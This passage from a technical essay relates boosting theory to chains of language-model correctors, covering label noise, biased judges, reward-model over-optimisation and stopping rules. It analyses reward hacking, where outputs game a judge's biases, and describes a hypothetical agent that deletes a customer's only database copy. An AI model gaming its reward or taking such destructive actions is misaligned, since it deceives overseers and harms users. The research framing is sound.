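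This happens because a large weight on x₁ would produce a very large loss on the flipped copies of the large-margin example. The booster therefore keeps that weight small and uses x₂ to raise the other scores. Each unit of weight on x₂ adds 5γ to the puller's score, subtracts only γ from each penalizer's score, and leaves the large-margin example's score unchanged. As a result, the booster misclassifies the two penalizers, which adds a small loss for each but avoids the much larger loss on the flipped copies.

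Early stopping does not help, because the booster can reach a bad vote in its first round on a suitably rotated version of the data. Limiting the total voting weight in advance also fails, on a different dataset. Long and Servedio also ran experiments with 21 yes-or-no features. They flipped 10% of the labels, and a simple majority vote would have been wrong on at most those labels. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost, which has a gentler loss, and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss is gentler still.

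Long and Servedio's result is a worst case, with data tailored to each loss and noise rate, so ordinary noisy data may do far less harm. The theorem also covers only weighted votes over a fixed set of rules, a restriction that became a point of dispute. Mansour, Nock and Williamson showed in *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) that the same kind of booster, with the same losses, succeeds on the same data if it builds decision trees instead of a weighted vote. A tree can give each distinct example its own score. With nine right labels for every wrong one, the best score under the exponential loss is ½ ln 9, or about 1.10, for every example, so all four are classified correctly. They published a version of the argument as *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023).

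The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Long and Servedio had already noted that a booster with unrestricted functions could give all errors the same loss. The disagreement is over the popular summary, "noise defeats convex boosting," which leaves out the type of model.

Language-model correctors are flexible, so they are closer to the trees than to a vote between two rules. The tree succeeds because its training data includes every example many times, which lets it average over the flips, and the analysis by Mansour and colleagues assumes training on the whole domain. But a corrector's training data usually includes only one recorded correction per prompt. If that correction is wrong, there are no correct ones to outweigh it, and a flexible model can memorise it.

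### What boosting can still guarantee

Some boosters provably tolerate random label flips at any rate η below 1/2. Long and Servedio describe methods that reach an accuracy of nearly 1 − η by building a branching program, which sends each example along a path that depends on the answers of earlier rules. No booster that uses its weak learner as a black box can guarantee a higher accuracy than that. Other methods use a non-convex loss that levels off, so they effectively ignore examples they get badly wrong. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) presents experiments in which one of these, BrownBoost, copes with random flips.

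Agnostic boosting makes no assumptions about where the errors come from. Ordinary boosting theory assumes that some rule in a reference class fits every label. The agnostic version only promises an error close to that of the best rule in the class, whatever that is. It measures rules by their correlation with the labels, which is 1 − 2 × error, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect rule scores 1. A weak learner must return a rule with

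correlation ≥ γ₀ × (best correlation in the reference class) − ε₀

for every distribution of labelled examples, with some fixed probability. Suppose the best reference rule has an error of 20%, so its correlation is 0.6. With γ₀ = 0.2 and ε₀ = 0.02, the weak learner must reach 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.1, which is an error of 45%. As the labels get noisier, the best correlation falls and the theory demands less of the weak learner.

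da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*, showed that any weak learner with γ₀ above ε₀ is enough. Their algorithm tries every possible relabelling of the training set, boosts on each, filters the results by their margins and picks the best on held-out data. This takes exponential time. da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026), in *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, reduced the number of calls to the weak learner to at most about n^(m₀+3), where m₀ is the number of examples that each call needs. That is polynomial in n, but hopeless if the weak learner is a language model that needs thousands of examples.

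With noisy labels, getting within ε of the best rule also takes on the order of 1/ε² examples instead of 1/ε, so coming within one percentage point can take about 100 times as many. The guarantee is relative to the best rule for the recorded labels, which is usually the right rule if the errors are random but shares any consistent bias in the judge.

### Why later correctors are more exposed

None of these theorems covers a chain of text correctors, but arithmetic suggests that noise should matter more as the chain grows. Suppose a training set contains 400 genuine errors by the upstream model and 50 faulty records, in which the answer was correct but the verdict or reference correction is wrong. Suppose also that each corrector fixes half of the remaining genuine errors and never matches the faulty records.

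| Corrector | Genuine errors left to learn from | Faulty records | Faulty share of apparent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| Second | 200 | 50 | 20% |
| Third | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Fourth | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Fifth | 25 | 50 | 67% |

The better the early correctors are at fixing real errors, the faster the share of bad data rises among the apparent errors left for later correctors. By the fifth, a corrector trained only on those apparent errors would learn mostly from bad data.

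The harm from noisy tokens depends on the training method. EnsemW2S gives extra weight to the tokens that the latest model got wrong, so it is sensitive to noise in the same way as AdaBoost. LLMBoost trains every model on all the tokens and adds only a small penalty for repeating earlier mistakes, so the clean tokens limit the effect of the noisy ones. The usual loss for language models also belongs to the same family as LogitBoost's. The error behind its updates, p − p̂, never exceeds 1 for any token, so a single faulty token can't dominate training as it can with exponential weights.

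Measurements on language models offer at most weak evidence on this question. EnsemW2S lost accuracy when its five models had equal votes, which would be expected if later models had specialised either in tokens that were wrong in the training data or in tokens that were correct but hard to predict. BoostLLM's score barely changed between five modules and 30, which looks like saturation rather than fitting noise. Neither experiment separates noise from difficulty. Developers could separate them by repeating Dietterich's experiment with correctors. They would corrupt a known share of the reference corrections, train chains of different lengths, and check whether the damage grows with each corrector.

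### Disputed verdicts and faulty corrections

Preference verdicts are noisy even when careful people give them. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the people who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair had a better answer and all judges made independent mistakes at the same rate q, two judges would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 73% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 16% of the time. That error rate is close to the noise level at which AdaBoost did worse than a single tree on most of Dietterich's datasets.

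Automated judges have a similar problem. In the 2026 software experiments by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, one judge compared each pair of patches in both orders and gave the same verdict both times for only 74% of the pairs. If one patch in each pair was better, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong for the other 26% of pairs, so at least 13% of all the verdicts were wrong.

Unlike the label flips in the theorems, however, real disagreement is not random. Much of it probably concerns pairs of answers that are about equally good, where a wrong verdict does little harm. Some of it reflects different tastes, so there is no single right verdict to recover. The 16% is therefore a rough guide to how much noise a corrector might face, but it does not measure how much damage that noise will do.

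Faulty reference corrections are a different problem, because a corrector such as Aligner learns to reproduce the whole text of each correction. The language models and people who wrote Aligner's reference corrections could have added a wrong date or removed a useful caveat. If such faults are isolated, they contain no pattern for the corrector to learn, and it can fit them only by memorising individual records. That takes a large model, many passes over the data, or a training set reduced to a few hard cases. A late corrector has such a training set if it trains only on the remaining errors.

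### Accidents in the upstream model's answers

Sampling is another source of noise, one that classical boosting doesn't have. Because a language model samples its answers, it may fail on a question and then succeed when asked again. An AdaBoost rule gives the same email the same label every time, so it repeats its mistakes.

This is a large effect even in recent models. In the same software experiments, GPT-5.4 nano failed on 33% of the tasks in an average attempt, but it failed on only 21% in all eight attempts. So over a third of the failures in an average attempt were on tasks the model solved at least once in eight tries.

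Suppose a user asks for a packing list for a winter trip, and the sampled answer leaves out gloves, which the reference correction adds. If the upstream model nearly always includes gloves, the omission was an accident, but a corrector trained on only this one answer to the prompt has no evidence of that. It may learn to add gloves to winter packing lists even when they are already listed. If it were trained on several answers to the same prompt, some with gloves and some without, it would have to learn to check whether the list already includes them. This is an inference about how such training could go wrong, and Aligner did not measure it.

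Selecting the failures for the next corrector makes the problem worse. Suppose the upstream model always fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts and has a 10% chance of failing on each of the other 900. One answer per prompt gives about 190 failures, of which about 90 are random. A corrector that only drew a new answer from the upstream model would leave about 109 of those 190 answers bad, so it would seem to repair 43% of the failures. It would also spoil about 81 of the 810 good answers, so the total would still be about 190. This effect is called regression to the mean, and it can make a useless corrector look good if it is tested only on past failures.

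Developers can measure the corrector's net gain, meaning repairs minus damage, in three settings: on the training prompts with the original answers, on the training prompts with newly sampled answers, and on held-out prompts with newly sampled answers. If the gain is 20 percentage points in the first setting, 9 in the second and 8 in the third, most of the apparent improvement came from accidents of the original sample. If the gains are 20, 19 and 8, the corrector has mostly memorised what to write for particular prompts. Each comparison on new samples should score the same answer before and after correction, because otherwise regression to the mean will affect the measured gain.

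Correctors that add to logits mostly avoid this kind of noise. BoostLLM and Transformer Copilot compute the upstream model's probabilities on fixed training text, so they measure its error exactly, without sampling, although the text itself can still be wrong. Energy functions like the one Deng and colleagues trained are more exposed, because they learn to distinguish human text from a finite set of model samples and could pick up quirks of that set.

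### Why margins do not protect a rewriting chain

The margin theorem, which allows a vote to grow indefinitely without overfitting, does not apply to a chain of rewriters, because the chain does not average its members' outputs and so has no margin. The proof replaces a long vote with a small random selection of its members, which works only because the vote is an average. In a chain, running three randomly chosen correctors out of ten would not give roughly the same answer as running all ten, and one late corrector that has memorised a false "fact" can insert it into the final text whatever the other nine did.

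A vote across several independent chains has margins. In the geometry problem from Bilal and colleagues, five of eight chains gave the right angle and each wrong angle got one vote, for a margin of 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.5. Such a vote can outweigh a random error in one chain, but not an error that all the chains learned from the same faulty training record, because they would all repeat it.

For correctors that add logits, the sum has the right form for the bound, but the bound is too large to be useful in practice. A corrector with one billion parameters, stored with 16 bits each, is one of about 2^(16 billion) possible models, so ln|H| is about 11 billion. With 50,000 training examples and θ = 0.5, the square root in the bound is about 3,100, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Large networks often do well on new data anyway, so developers have to test such correctors to find out whether they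 overfit.

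## When do chained corrections make alignment worse?

Random errors in the verdicts tend to cancel as the data grow, but a judge's biases do not. If a judge consistently favours longer or more confident answers, every corrector in the chain is trained towards that preference, and with more verdicts the correctors only learn it more precisely.

Bias is also harder to detect than noise. A test on new questions exposes a corrector that has memorised random errors. But a judge's preference for length carries over to new questions, so a corrector that has learned it will still score well if the same judge grades the test.

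### How a biased judge misleads a chain

Suppose an answer starts with a true quality of 60 out of 100, and each correction adds a paragraph. The first paragraph raises quality by 3 points because it contains something the user needs, and the second raises it by 1. The next three make the useful part harder to find and lower quality by 1, 3 and 5 points. The judge's score reflects these changes accurately but also includes 6 points for every extra paragraph.

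| Corrections | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 63 | 69 |
| 2 | 64 | 76 |
| 3 | 63 | 81 |
| 4 | 60 | 84 |
| 5 | 55 | 85 |

The third, fourth and fifth correctors do harm, and the final answer is worse than the original, even though all five correctors have an edge by the judge's measure. Averaging 100 verdicts per answer would cut the judge's random scatter to a tenth but leave the bonus at 6 points.

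A judge's errors cause trouble when they differ between the answers a system can produce. A judge who adds the same constant to every score still ranks all answers correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Wahi describes a production system where a change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had picked up the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

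### Over-optimising a reward model

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with six billion parameters replaced the human judges. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a language model against a proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. As the optimisation got stronger, the proxy score kept rising, while the score from the larger reward model rose and then fell.

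They measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new system's answers, of ln(new probability / original probability), so it is zero if nothing has changed. For the best of n answers it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true gain from best-of-n selection closely followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to about 147 samples. With about 22,000 samples, d is 3 and the gain is down to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher true scores.

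Gao and colleagues note that simple random noise cannot explain the decline they saw, which requires some other kind of error. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of every proxy gain would be real. That share would be the variance of the true score divided by the total variance, or half if the true score and the noise had equal variances. Selecting for a higher proxy score would then raise the true score by less than the proxy score, but would never lower it.

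*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-n and similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise or fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem doesn't cover chains of rewriters, so a chain's quality could in principle rise and fall several times.

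Over-optimisation also occurs without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods such as DPO, and that correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The selection effect also occurs outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that choosing among more candidate actions for a robot increasingly favoured those with over-optimistic scores.

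*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how much more data would help. The researchers repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of samples, up to 8,192, at which true quality peaked. The height of the peak grew extremely slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

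They also proved a limit of this form. If true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. That is 37% more for 500 times as much data. The experimental pattern persisted when random noise reversed a third of the verdicts.

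Both sets of experiments treat the large reward model's scores as true quality, including any bias in them, so neither set measures how far those scores would diverge from human interests.

### Repeated revision

Repeated revision can produce the same divergence without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 23 college application essays five times. A second copy of the model scored each version and suggested changes. Three human raters scored each essay with the same guide, without knowing its history. In the last round the human scores fell, while the model judge's scores stayed high.

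The dialogue seems to have inflated the judge's scores. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. When the author and the judge saw different amounts of the history, the gap between the judge and the human raters was no longer statistically significant. The judge and the human raters agreed on steady improvement only for grammar and punctuation, not for depth, detail or style. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the human scores for its essays were rising again by the end. These models are old, but the result suggests keeping the judge from seeing the conversation that produced the answer, as a simple precaution.

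Quality can also decline when no judge guides the revisions. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for advice to rice farmers based on a statistical analysis of 28 fields. The model then revised its advice ten times, producing more statistics and charts before each revision. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language-model judges scored all eleven versions from 1 to 7, in random order and without knowing which round each came from.

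| Version | Crop scientists | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.68 | 4.78 |
| Best round | 4.91 (round 3) | 6.21 (round 4) |
| Round 10 | 2.64 | 5.18 |

The early revisions helped by replacing vague advice about shallow flooding with specific water depths and temperature thresholds. Later versions were long and discussed costs, although the dataset had no economic data. Both the scientists and the language models gave these versions higher marks for considering costs. The language models ranked the rounds in a similar order to the scientists, and their highest-scoring round was close to the scientists'. But they scored the last version above the original, while the scientists scored it well below. This is a single case, and the model had new charts to work into every version, so a corrector trained to copy good answers might behave better.

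*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) found that without a judge to reject bad revisions, answers became wordier and the ninth version beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons.

Even for code, where a program can measure the result, the measurement can be a poor proxy for the real task. An earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026) examined agents that repeatedly optimised code. The proxy improved without any improvement on the real task in 73.8% of the runs on graphics-processor code and 46.8% of those on algorithm problems.

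### Why a panel of judges only partly helps

Averaging the scores of several reward models should help if the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with 25 reward models for each task and model size, which they made by pretraining five models that differed only in their random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

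Panels of five reward models were more robust than single models, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. But the whole panel shared some errors. Summaries optimised for factual accuracy became too short, those optimised for general quality became too long, and chat assistants overused formulaic layouts.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit with a standard formula. If each of J judges has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

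σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6σ² and a hundred reduce it to 0.505σ², but no number of judges can reduce it below 0.5σ².

Afrin and Shihab also proved that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge adds 6 points per paragraph, their scores are identical to those of unbiased judges in a world where each paragraph really is worth 6 points more. The judges would agree in both worlds, so their agreement is no evidence against a shared bias. Detecting the bias takes outside evidence, such as an exact test of the answer or verdicts from people without that bias.

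*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows this happening in training. Using several models as evaluators gave a smoother reward signal than using one. But after a period of real improvement, the reward kept rising while true accuracy on GSM8K fell, just as it had with a single evaluator.

### The largest gain for a given change

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated exactly how much reward a system can gain for a given departure from the original model. They start from the usual aim of alignment training, which is to maximise the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence. A small λ means that large changes are cheap. The best possible new distribution is

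π(answer) = π₀(answer) × exp(r(answer)/λ) / Z,

where π₀ is the upstream model, r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = λ ln(π/π₀) + λ ln Z. Now average r over the new system's answers and subtract its average over the upstream model's answers. The ln Z terms cancel, leaving

gain = λ × [KL(π from π₀) + KL(π₀ from π)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. Suppose a model gives a good answer (reward 1) or a bad one (reward 0) with equal probability. Setting λ = 1 raises the probability of the good answer to 0.73. The gain is 0.23, and the two divergences are 0.11 and 0.12.

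Earlier work had described the gain as proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues say their result disproves this as a general law. When rewards are normally distributed, both formulas give σ√(2K), so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence, and returns diminish even with a perfect judge.

The solution has the same form as the energy-based corrections that Deng and colleagues trained, with −r/λ as the energy. Applying the same correction k times with λ = 1 is therefore equivalent to applying it once with λ = 1/k, so a longer chain acts like a smaller λ.

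Suppose the upstream model gives good answers 30% of the time, weak ones 69% and heavily padded ones 1%. Good answers have a true reward of 1, and all others have a true reward of 0. A biased judge also gives 1 to good answers and 0 to weak ones, but it gives 2 to padded ones. The table shows percentages of answers, except in the last column.

| Corrections | Good answers, ideal judge | Good answers, biased judge | Padded answers, biased judge | Biased judge's average score |
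|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 54 | 52 | 5 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 76 | 64 | 16 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 96 | 35 | 64 | 1.62 |
| 10 | >99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 2.00 |

After one correction the bias hardly matters, because padded answers are rare. But every correction multiplies their odds relative to good answers by e, and by the fourth they dominate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved more generally that an error in the proxy reward enters the result through exp(error/λ), so its influence grows exponentially as λ falls.

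The limit on the gain also applies to rewriters, because it holds for any distribution of final answers with the same divergence. In practice it constrains them less, because a rewriter can produce answers that were almost impossible under the upstream model, which makes the divergence, and therefore the limit, very large.

In experiments on safety and summarisation, keeping the best of up to 10,000 samples came close to the theoretical limit on reward gain at every divergence. Two common reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it. The experiments measured the gain with the same reward model used for optimisation, so coming close to the limit does not guarantee better answers.

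Monteiro Paes and colleagues also proved that averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the result and the ideal one in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors average out to zero. They leave systematic bias to future work, and the shared errors in Eisenstein and colleagues' panels are systematic.

### When correctors have different aims

Even with unbiased judges, a corrector that serves one aim can undo corrections that serve another. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests are ordinary and 100 are dangerous. The upstream model gives useful answers to 600 of the ordinary requests and unsafe answers to 40 of the dangerous ones. A safety corrector repairs 90% of the unsafe answers, which leaves 4. A helpfulness corrector then makes another 180 ordinary answers useful, but it also adds details that turn a quarter of the 96 safe answers unsafe. Unsafe answers rise from 4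 to 28, but the overall share of acceptable answers also rises, from 69.6% to 85.2%, so someone who checked only that share would approve the second corrector.

If the helpfulness corrector ran first, it would increase unsafe answers from 40 to 55, and the safety corrector would then reduce them to 5 or 6. This suggests putting the safety corrector last, although it may then weaken useful answers with needless warnings or refusals.

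The closest measurements of the effect of order come from retraining models on one aim after another, which is only an analogy for correctors that act on outputs. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO in two stages. They measured how much more strongly the model favoured the preferred answer in each pair than it had before training. On one dataset, HH-RLHF, later helpfulness training cut the gain in harmlessness by 23.6%. In the reverse order, harmlessness training cut the gain in helpfulness by 68.8%. Training on harmlessness first gave slightly better final results on both aims.

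On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the safety signal is much stronger, later helpfulness training did not reduce harmlessness, and the average preference for the harmless answer grew. Averages also do not show that the model's preference weakened on some pairs and strengthened on others.

*OrthAlign* (2025) reports that training only on helpfulness lowered the share of harmless answers from 46.7% to 38.5%. Its method is meant to keep each round of training from interfering with the others, but the order still mattered. Training on harmlessness last gave 92.7% harmless answers and a helpfulness win rate of 61.9%, while training on helpfulness last gave 88.1% and 71.1%.

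By contrast, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents kept their safety gains after later helpfulness training. However, training on safety and helpfulness, in either order or together, did not lead the agents to strategies that were both safe and helpful, even though the dataset contained some.

A single corrector for several aims avoids the question of order. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaAligner*, trained one that reads a list of aims in its prompt, so that users can change the aims without retraining. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred an answer to the dataset's reference answer, before and after correction. These are the changes for Claude 3 Sonnet's answers, in percentage points:

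| Corrector size | Harmless | Helpful | Humorous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters | −3.8 | +1.6 | +13.2 | +3.6 |
| 7 billion parameters | +19.2 | +19.1 | +26.2 | +21.5 |

The small corrector made the answers funnier but less harmless, and the loss is not visible in its average gain. The larger one improved all three qualities, so an apparent conflict between aims can be partly due to a corrector's limited ability. But some conflicts remained with larger correctors. When Yang and colleagues added fairness as an aim, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter correctors made answers fairer but less readable and less factually accurate.

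Training a single judge on both helpfulness and harmlessness has problems too. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models trained on both aims did not consistently match those trained on one. It also found that models trained on harmlessness did better than those trained on helpfulness on adversarial helpfulness tests, which penalise answers that only look helpful. To learn whether a corrector worsens answers to a particular group of requests, a developer therefore needs separate results for that group, and preferably a judge suited to it.

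### What output correction cannot reach

Even a perfect corrector changes only the answers that pass through it. However many correctors are stacked, the upstream model's weights stay the same, and so does its tendency to produce answers that need correcting. Retraining the model on corrected answers, as in Aligner's three rounds, can change that tendency.

This matters most when the upstream model takes actions as well as writing text. Suppose an agent that has to free up disk space deletes the only copy of a customer database and then writes a report. A corrector at the end can make the report more honest or more polite, but it cannot restore the database, and it might even remove an odd sentence that would have alerted a human reader. To prevent the deletion, a corrector would have to check each action before the agent carries it out. Even then, it could miss a harmful plan made of steps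 that each look harmless. These arguments are based on how the systems work, and the experiments described here do not test them.

A request that bypasses the chain gets none of its protection. This can happen if an engineer connects an internal tool directly to the upstream model, the correctors time out under heavy load, or someone steals the weights. If the upstream model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests and the chain reduces this to 0.5%, sending a random 2% of traffic around the chain raises the overall rate to only 0.59%. But people who want harmful answers have a reason to look for the unprotected route, where they would get them at least 5% of the time.

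The main reply is that leaving the upstream model unchanged has advantages. Developers can test a frozen model once and keep relying on the results, whereas Bhandari and colleagues' experiments show that retraining for one aim can weaken another. A separate corrector also lets developers store each answer before and after correction and see exactly what changed. Wahi similarly points out that people can read, compare and roll back prompts, while a model's weights are available but hard to interpret. But reading a prompt does not reveal all its effects, since a small change in wording can change behaviour a lot. A corrector is itself a neural network, so developers can easily inspect its edits but not how it produces them.

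Replacing a corrector also takes little compute. Across three datasets, Yang and colleagues trained the 1.1-billion-parameter MetaAligner in about 120 GPU-hours and the 7-billion-parameter one in about 243, compared with 1,892 for reinforcement learning on several objectives with a 7-billion-parameter model. The same corrector then worked with ten upstream models, including two whose weights were not public.

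These advantages are strongest with one corrector. In a longer chain, the second corrector may have learned to repair the typical mistakes of the first. If developers then replace the first corrector, the second receives inputs unlike any in its training data, so they have to test the whole chain again even though the upstream model has not changed.

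## How can correction size, stopping and testing limit the harm?

Boosting usually protects against harmful late learners by adding only a fraction of each learner's output and by stopping early. Both methods can also be used with correctors that add logits. Rewriting has no exact equivalent of adding a fraction of an output, so the main protection for a chain of rewriting correctors is to test each one before keeping it.

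### Why small steps help

Smaller fractions ν improve gradient boosting's predictions, but Friedman reported diminishing returns below ν = 0.125 in a 1999 version of the gradient boosting paper, quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *How to Configure the Gradient Boosting Algorithm*. He also found that classification error barely changed after 200 rounds, so the exact stopping point beyond that hardly mattered.

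Part of the benefit probably comes from averaging. Suppose a corrector's output contains a random error with variance 1, caused by accidents of training such as the order of the data. Adding the corrector in full adds all of that variance. Adding ten such correctors at a tenth each gives about the same total correction, but if their errors are independent, the variance of the total error is only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. This calculation ignores the shrinking of the residual between rounds. If the error comes from a wrong label in the training data, however, all ten correctors learn it, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

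Smaller steps require more correctors, which takes a lot of compute when each corrector is a language model. If each corrector predicts three quarters of the current residual, five correctors with ν = 0.1 still leave 68% of the original residual, while five with ν = 0.5 leave about 10%. A chain of five therefore needs much larger fractions than Friedman's, perhaps closer to LLMBoost's weight of 0.3.

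### How fast boosting overfits

Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, calculated exactly how the error changes with each round when the learner is a smoother. As in the earlier smoother example, the data split into components, and the learner captures a fixed share s of each one. Let μ be the true size of a component and σ² the variance of the noise in it. After k rounds of fitting residuals, the expected squared error of that component is

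μ²(1 − s)^(2k) + σ²(1 − (1 − s)^k)².

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from the part of the signal that the fit still misses. The second is the variance, which comes from the noise that the fit has absorbed. With s = 0.2, μ = 2 and σ = 1, they change as follows:

| Rounds | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.56 | 0.04 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
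| 7 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bias falls exponentially, and the variance eventually grows by exponentially smaller amounts, so stopping a little late adds little error. Even endless boosting raises the error only to the noise variance, where the fit reproduces the training data exactly. Bühlmann and Yu suggest this partly explains why boosting resists overfitting. But the error on a component with no signal grows in every round, so the overall result depends on how much of the data is signal.

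It also depends on how weak the learner is. Bühlmann and Yu proved that boosting improves on a single fit if every component that the learner does not capture completely satisfies

μ²/σ² > 1/(1 − s)² − 1.

The signal's square must be at least 0.56 times the noise variance for s = 0.2, and at least 24 times for s = 0.8. A strong learner captures most of the signal in the first round, so later rounds mostly add noise. Shrinkage helps here because it multiplies s by ν, which makes the learner weaker.

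The theorem covers linear learners, and language models are not linear. A large corrector that can memorise its training data is more like a learner with s close to 1, so it may absorb most of the noise in its first round. If it does, the slow growth of the variance does not protect against overfitting.

### When shrinkage only delays overfitting

Zhang and Yu (2005), in *Boosting with early stopping*, proved that as the training set grows, boosting with a suitable stopping rule approaches the lowest expected loss that any weighted sum of the available learners can reach. The theorem requires the limits on step size in each round to add up to infinity, so that the weighted sum can reach any target. The squares of these limits must have a finite sum, which prevents large oscillations. Limits of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions, but 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on fail the first because they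 never add up to more than 1.65.

Boosting must also stop at the right time. The sum of the step sizes before stopping has to grow with the number of training examples n, but not too fast. For simple learners such as small trees, it must grow more slowly than √n with the logistic loss and more slowly than ln n with AdaBoost's exponential loss.

Zhang and Yu also derived an error bound for logistic boosting with a constant step size. If the step size is at most 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, the bound depends on the sum of the steps but not on the size of each one. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 steps of 0.01 and 10,000 steps of 0.001 have the same bound.

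Their simulations agree. With 100 training examples, the fit had roughly the right shape after 32 rounds but looked random after 1,024, even though the training error kept falling. In a similar test, large and small steps gave much the same results when they added up to the same total. The theory also implies that with more data, boosting can run longer and the exact stopping point matters less.

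Boosting must still be stopped at some point, even with infinitely small steps. *Behavior of linear L2-boosting algorithms in the vanishing learning rate asymptotic* (2020) analyses this limit and finds underfitting early and overfitting later. If a developer cuts ν from 0.5 to 0.05 and runs ten times as many rounds, the chain will fit about as much of the noise in its labels as before. The smaller steps still average out random variation in training and let the developer stop closer to the best stopping point.

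Bühlmann and Yu recommend deciding when to stop boosting by monitoring the error on a test set or using cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. For a chain of language models, cross-validation would mean training every corrector several times, so a separate test set is usually more practical.

### What is a smaller correction to a text?

Applying half of a numerical correction usually helps, but a partly applied text edit can be worse than no edit. Suppose a corrector converts a recipe from ounces to grams, changing "4 ounces of flour" to "113 grams of flour". If a limit on edits lets it change the number but not the unit, the recipe will call for 113 ounces of flour.

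Scaling down a corrector's logits is true shrinkage, but it changes only the probability of a mistake, which is just as serious when it occurs. Suppose the upstream model's two options for vinegar and bleach are "mix" and "never mix", and "mix" has a logit 2 higher, which gives it a probability of 88%. A corrector that adds 4 to the logit of "never mix" lowers this to 12%. Half of that correction makes the two equally likely, so half of the answers are still dangerous. Full correction is better for a serious error that the corrector identifies reliably.

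Limiting the size of edits resembles shrinkage but isn't equivalent to it, because a small edit can change the meaning more than a large one. Adding "never" can reverse an instruction, while reordering a list may move many words without changing the meaning. A limit still stops a corrector from rewriting a whole answer in its own style, so it may reduce the drift in length and tone that comes with repeated rewriting.

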